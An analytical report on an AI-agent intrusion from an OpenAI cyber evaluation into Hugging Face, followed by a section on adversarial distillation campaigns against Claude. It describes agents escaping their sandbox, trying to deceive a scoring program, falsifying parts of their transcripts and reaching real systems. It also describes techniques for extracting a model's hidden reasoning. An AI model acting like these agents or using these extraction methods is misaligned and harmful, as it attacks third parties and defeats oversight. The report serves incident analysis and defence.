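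The indicators were useful here because the three traces together let two companies recognize that they were investigating the same incident. None of the traces would have helped much against a different attacker.

### Why investigators turned to an open-weight model

Hugging Face's staff could not read 17,000 recorded events by hand in a reasonable time, so they tried to analyse them with leading commercial models. This involved sending the models real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's.

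The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download the model's weights, and Hugging Face ran it on its own machines. The team used it to decode the agents' messages, rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

Running the model internally also avoided sending the logs to an outside company during the break-in. The logs contained working credentials, so an extra copy would have added a security risk.

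Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it, but does not consider its experience an argument against safety filters. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly advises keeping a model in reserve. One of its experts compares AI-assisted forensics to an electric bicycle, which the rider can still pedal when the battery dies. Investigators used these techniques for many years without AI, only more slowly.

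A reserve model also needs powerful computers that the attacker doesn't control and a copy of the weights that staff checked beforehand. Nobody should have to download unchecked weights from a model hub during an intrusion there.

Providers could help by approving security teams in advance and giving them access to less restricted models. Without advance approval, an intruder could pose as a victim in urgent need of help. Some victims would still not want to send their logs outside the company.

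### The alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server to exchange messages with other agents, and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

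On 5 July, after the package server failed, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed a credential that many tests shared and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 12:06 a.m. the agents had reached the internet again.

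| Layer | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on cyberattacks | Absent | OpenAI switched them off for the test |
| Sandbox without direct internet access | Failed | Agents got out through the package server |
| Separate credentials for each test | Absent | Until July, tests shared a credential that agents used to exchange messages |
| Rebuilding the package server | Delayed the attack | Agents were back on the internet about two days later |
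| Outbound network controls | Delayed the attack | They denied one agent's direct attempt on 9 July, but the agent found another way out |
| Network and account monitoring | Revealed the activity | Alarms went off on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Absent | OpenAI had concentrated it on coding agents, not research tests |
| Stopping a suspicious test | Failed | OpenAI first stopped the ExploitGym runs over their behaviour on 19 July |

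The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes the breach fairly. Detection worked at least twice before the break-in, but staff treated the June alarm as a problem with a test and the July alarm as one with a server. They do not seem to have asked what the agents might do next.

Responders now have little time to act on an alarm. The one that finally led to action went off at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, so the monitoring should have been more independent of the systems it watched.

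Some of the agents active that day used a different model from the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping a test therefore does not remove an intruder if its keys still work and agents in the next test can read them.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it with hindsight, and an earlier alarm helps only if someone acts on it. The new rule for serious alerts may matter more. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

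### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

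Hugging Face and OpenAI had concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR gives a different explanation. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to deceive it. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never added that check.

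Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing broken tasks would therefore be an easy preventive measure, but they have to be identified first.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs used by its graders or monitors. These findings are hard to compare without knowing which records METR and OpenAI each examined. Either way, a developer should record an agent's actions on a system the agent cannot reach, as it would for an employee who might delete logs.

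The outside investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI excluded its own response and planned repairs from the scope. The explanation of why staff let the tests continue in June therefore comes from OpenAI, which had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigation's report, although METR says that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of the reading.

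### Containing the next test

A cyber evaluation is hard to secure because the developer deliberately removes the model's restraints and gives it hacking tools. The environment around the model therefore has to provide all the protection.

OpenAI now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines, which isolate it better from the host computer. Two independent sets of network rules, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster, limit what the code can contact. OpenAI also removed the package server from this environment and added decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is building a way to shut down all tests of one type at once.

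Despite the changes, another incident on 20 September led OpenAI to pause tool use on its most capable models, as Crosley notes. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got past a filter on DNS queries and contacted an outside chatbot.

Anthropic searched the records of its own evaluations in response to the Hugging Face disclosures. It found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during tests run with outside companies. The company said it had largely relied on a single layer of protection in these tests and had overlooked such tests when it hardened security across the company that spring. When a contractor's network configuration is the only barrier, one mistake by the contractor can give a model access to real systems. A developer can add a second barrier, such as an outbound block that the contractor cannot change, and can monitor the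 model's actions from its own side of the connection.

Anthropic used another company's incident to decide what to look for in old logs, and found problems that its monitoring had missed. This kind of search is worth copying, and Ray operators needed to do one after the first ShadowRay report.

### How other defenders used the findings

JFrog fixed the package server. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. Every company using the software benefits from the fixes, including those outside AI.

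Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the attack to detection rules its customers can switch on. The rules flag behaviour such as reading credentials or contacting an unusual destination, even when the program doing it is an approved AI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had hundreds of security chiefs review an initial post-mortem that it released on 27 July.

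METR wants companies to go further and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Many of these cases may have been harmless, but they make it harder to treat the July attack as an isolated event.

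Schneier asked why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. OpenAI did not direct the agents to attack Hugging Face, so intent would be difficult to prove. But OpenAI discovered the takeover of its package server on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests two days later, which makes carelessness a stronger charge than malice.

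### A new kind of attacker or old weaknesses

OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and a critical change in the threats organisations face. One of METR and Redwood's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, considers it a major warning shot. Dubach, however, finds the failure ordinary once the drama is removed, because a test had powerful tools, plenty of time and a way out.

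Each reading is well supported for a different half of the attack. At OpenAI, the agents found several zero-days in one product within a few weeks, which would be impressive for a skilled human team. At Hugging Face, they mostly used stolen keys and excessive permissions, which security teams have warned about for decades. Storing the keys more securely would have slowed the agents just as it would slow a human attacker.

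The speed and scale of the attack are new. The agents went from running code on one server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours, and they shared each discovery with hundreds of other agents. Hugging Face says in the timeline quoted by noze that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Seven hundred copies of a model working over a weekend do not fit well into any of RAND's classes of attacker.

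This changes the order of a developer's work more than its content. Fixing a misconfigured account that might have gone unnoticed for years is now urgent, and an alarm on Friday night can't wait until Monday. SANS points out that these agents were loud and repetitive because nobody had told them to be stealthy, and it advises companies to also rehearse for a quieter attack.

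## Large-scale copying of models through their APIs

A distillation attack requires only enough accounts to send millions of questions to a competitor's model, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws and steal keys to get into Hugging Face.

### How one model learns from another's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a more capable one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, stores the answers, removes the bad ones and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. Each token in the teacher's answer adds −ln p to the student's total error, where p is the probability the student gave that token. A token given a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, while one given 0.9 adds 0.1. As training reduces the total error over many answers, the student's answers come to resemble the teacher's.

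Companies routinely distil their own large models (teachers) into smaller, cheaper ones (students). A February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum uses the term "authorised distillation" for this and for uses that an open model's licence permits. The owner of a model can also train the student on the teacher's internal signals, such as the probability it gives every possible next token. An outsider sees only the finished text, but an attacker can still use that text to train a student without the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights and will not be an exact copy.

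The Forum calls this copying adversarial distillation when someone does it covertly, usually in breach of the developer's terms of use. The most valuable material is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers usually hide it, so attackers design prompts to reveal it. They may also ask the model to criticise draft reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. An honest researcher might send any of these prompts, which is why the Forum considers detection a significant technical challenge.

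The student may learn the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its own research found distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. If so, a developer can't solve the problem by having its model refuse dangerous questions.

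### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
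| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. DeepSeek used some prompts to have Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It used others to have Claude score answers and so serve as a reward model, which rates another model's attempts during training.

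Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The companies reached Claude through proxy services that resell access. These services spread requests over large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

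Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence", in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. The metadata would be strong evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. The timing is weaker evidence, since many customers switch to a new model on the day it comes out.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have replied publicly. China has rejected such claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

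Critics question whether the practice is as unusual as Anthropic suggests. Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". Tom's Hardware points out that American companies have themselves been accused of training on pirated books and articles taken from the web. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with other developers' models, including one of Moonshot's. These objections are more about fairness than about the facts. Moonshot releases its models' weights openly, whereas the accounts Anthropic describes used false identities.

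### What others saw, and what followed

OpenAI had made similar accusations less than two weeks earlier. In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, it said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect its models' answers automatically and used other companies' routing services to hide their origin.

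Google's account is less centred on China. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attempts by researchers and private companies around the world to copy models. In one campaign, the attacker sent the Gemini model over 100,000 prompts telling it to write its reasoning in the user's language, apparently to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning.

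Anthropic's September report adds campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The totals cover different periods, so the last column gives a rough daily average for comparison.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
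| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, and this instruction made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in the new pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the three companies used the same resellers.

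According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot then presented Claude's answers as the work of its own model and kept some of the exchanges for training. The forwarded requests included secrets, such as working credentials for a Russian government database. A business that sends confidential material to an AI provider may therefore expose it to a company it has never dealt with.

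The other two companies obtained conversations in ways that are harder to stop. SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company and, Anthropic believes, used it to collect customers' conversations. The prompts may come from people using Claude for their own ordinary needs, so they need not look suspicious.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name five of the same companies and add StepFun, and they describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Their list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so either some of the data went into later models or the list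 is wrong. The agencies also don't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the American models' answers.

### Finding accounts that work together

The 24,000 accounts in the February case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, no more than many honest programmers might have. A detector that examines one account at a time could easily miss them.

Investigators therefore look for accounts that share a payment card or IP address, or that repeatedly become active at the same time. If enough of these links join several hundred accounts, investigators can study the group as a single customer.

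Prompts can also link accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. A detector can remove the parts that change, such as the name of a dataset, and compare what remains.

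The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for cheap subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large company. Such heavy use is a warning sign because some attackers share premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

A company has to keep records long enough to compare them if it wants to find these patterns. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a move towards keeping data from the most capable models for 30 days, since some attacks become visible only over many requests. That could conflict with the needs of customers who chose Claude on the condition that Anthropic would store none of their data.

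### Why most alarms can be wrong

False alarms are as much a problem with customers' accounts as with employees. In an illustrative example, a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector finds 99 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

- Fraudulent accounts flagged: 24,000 × 0.99 = 23,760
- Honest accounts flagged: 9,976,000 × 0.01 = 99,760
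- Share of alarms that are right: 23,760 ÷ (23,760 + 99,760) = about 19 per cent

If the company banned every flagged account, it would lose about four honest customers for each fraudulent one. It can do much better by running a second check on the flagged accounts, if the two checks make different mistakes. In the table, the second check catches 90 per cent of the remaining fraudulent accounts.

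| Arrangement (illustrative) | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 23,760 | 99,760 | 19% |
| Second check that wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts left | 21,384 | 998 | 96% |
| Second check that wrongly flags half of the honest accounts left | 21,384 | 49,880 | 30% |
| One detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% | 23,760 | 9,976 | 70% |

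The third row is a case where the errors overlap. Students on a university course may share a network, pay through the same department and send nearly identical prompts for an assignment. They could trigger checks on addresses, payments and prompts all at once, although they have done nothing wrong. A reviewer looking at the group would probably recognise the assignment, and could check with the university before closing any accounts.

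Review is practical because investigators can judge a network as a whole, so a team could carefully examine a few hundred groups instead of 120,000 accounts. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, which also makes it harder for the organisation to continue with its remaining accounts.

In October, Anthropic reported a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The effect on honest customers depends on what the company counted. If it counted individual requests, a customer who sends 1,000 a day could have up to one blocked each day, on average.

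### Identity checks and rate limits

A company can also make fraudulent accounts harder to open. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which attackers had exploited most often. By September it could require users to verify their identity when it saw signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it banned anyone who failed the check.

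Identity checks work less well against stolen API keys, because the key belongs to a real customer who has already passed them. They also do not stop an attacker from buying conversations from someone else.

Rate limits restrict how much each account can use the model, but an attacker can get round them by opening more accounts. With an illustrative limit of 100 exchanges per account per day, 24,000 accounts could still complete 16 million exchanges in about a week. Low rate limits therefore need to be combined with strict identity checks, so that an attacker needs many accounts and each one is hard to open.

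### Making the answers less useful

Developers can also reduce what an attacker learns from each answer. For example, Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. A student model trained on these summaries learns the main steps but misses much of the detail, including false starts and corrections.

An AI agent also writes short explanations between its actions, and these can reveal similar information. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has a smaller model rewrite passages of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. Honest users also lose some detail, which matters most when they want to understand why an agent made a mistake.

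In assessing these defences, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* considers a distillation attack successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to achieve a real improvement in coding, offensive cyber or biology tests. The transcript threshold is low compared with the known campaigns. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February case would meet it unless the average transcript contained more than 15 exchanges.

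To test the defences, Anthropic took models that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned them on transcripts from its real service. The defences clearly reduced how much the models improved on coding and cyber tests, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get round them. At the time they protected only Fable 5, and a bug had weakened the paraphrasing on part of the service for a few days after launch.

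Attackers have found several ways to recover the hidden reasoning. One attacker asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Another tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few techniques that worked in a larger attack. A low average success rate is therefore only partly reassuring, since an attacker can drop the techniques that fail.

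OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test in which automated attackers adapted their methods to recover hidden reasoning. They succeeded in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If each success produced one complete record, collecting 10,000 records would take about 5 million attempts, up from about 18,500. The extra attempts would also give OpenAI many more chances to detect the attack. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and outside attackers may find methods that its automated ones did not.

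Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods have cut the data distillers collect from its real service by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and bans or limits persistent offenders, whom it may also charge for blocked requests.

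An attacker keeps ten times as much data after a 90 per cent cut as after a 99 per cent cut. Even a 99 per cent cut to a campaign as big as Alibaba's would leave as much data as 1.5 million exchanges provided before the cut. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so a campaign that avoided detection altogether would make the improvement look bigger than it was.

The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected attackers, so that a student model trained on them learns less. Google says it already has defences that can degrade a student's performance. Altering answers avoids alerting attackers, but it is risky when many alarms are false, because a legitimate customer who receives a slightly worse answer may never know to complain, as they could if the request failed. A developer should therefore alter answers only after a much stricter review than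 it needs for an identity check.

### From a threat report to a new rule

The handling of Claude's hidden reasoning shows how a developer can use one attacker's method to defend against others. In a multi-turn conversation, Claude may need its earlier reasoning to continue. The API gives the customer a reference, called a thinking signature, and later uses it to look up the full text. Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the original reasoning. DeepSeek used the same technique.

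Anthropic introduced a rule called preserved thinking with Claude Fable 5.1. The rule prevented new API accounts from changing the messages, tools or standing instructions that surround a piece of reasoning during a conversation. Anthropic says such changes are a common and publicly documented distillation technique but also have legitimate uses, for which it offers alternatives. It has since extended the rule to all API accounts that use Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

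The rule should remain effective longer than a ban on the accounts involved. Moonshot can buy access to new accounts in a day, but they will face the same restriction. Initially exempting older accounts spared existing customers a sudden change, but it also made those accounts more valuable to thieves.

Anthropic's September report follows a similar principle. It lists domains and an internet address linked to a network of deceptive dating apps, which other companies can block. For the distillation campaigns, it mainly describes techniques, which other developers can test against their own models. Google publishes its findings in a regular series. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity seen in Gemini and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

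Hultquist (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, expects distillation attacks to spread from the leading laboratories to other companies that offer models to customers. Google's example is a model adapted for financial analysis, which a competitor might want to copy. Small companies probably have no team to investigate networks of accounts, so published techniques may help them most.

Developers also share information privately. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Developers could also share such indicators through the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement for exchanging threat information, but it is unclear how much they do. The Forum's public brief on distillation explains methods and targets but lists no addresses or account patterns.

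One of the September cases shows why developers need to cooperate. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities, but Anthropic's safeguards made this difficult, so Zhipu's employees turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A quick warning would have given the other company a chance to prepare.

An attacker who divides requests among three developers and two cloud services may look like a small customer to each of them, so the agencies recommend comparing activity across these companies and the services that resell their models. Developers could compare hashes of payment details or internet addresses without exchanging customers' conversations. Short values such as addresses are easy to recover from a plain hash, so the developers would need to compute the hashes with a shared secret key.

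### Whether company reports are marketing

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and reporting that they want to copy Claude implies that Claude is worth copying. In its February post, Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for American export controls on chips, a policy it has long supported. Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't examine the logs behind them.

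The reports are harder to dismiss as marketing because OpenAI and Google described similar attempts in the same month, and the American agencies later named most of the same companies. These sources are not fully independent, since the developers compete with the same Chinese companies and the agencies may have relied partly on what the developers told them. Still, for the reports to be false, three rival developers would have to be wrong in much the same way.

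Anthropic has also published unflattering details about itself. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which is surprising because Anthropic had announced better detection in February. The Tribune reports that Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by turning away malicious networks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports but came to value them for disclosing alarming information that it did not have to reveal. His praise depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst of it.

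The accusation that Chinese companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale is therefore more credible than the claims about how much they gained from it or how well the new defences work. Anthropic could let an outside auditor check a sample of its attributions against the original logs. Independent researchers could test the defences by trying to extract reasoning from the live service and training a model on what they obtain.
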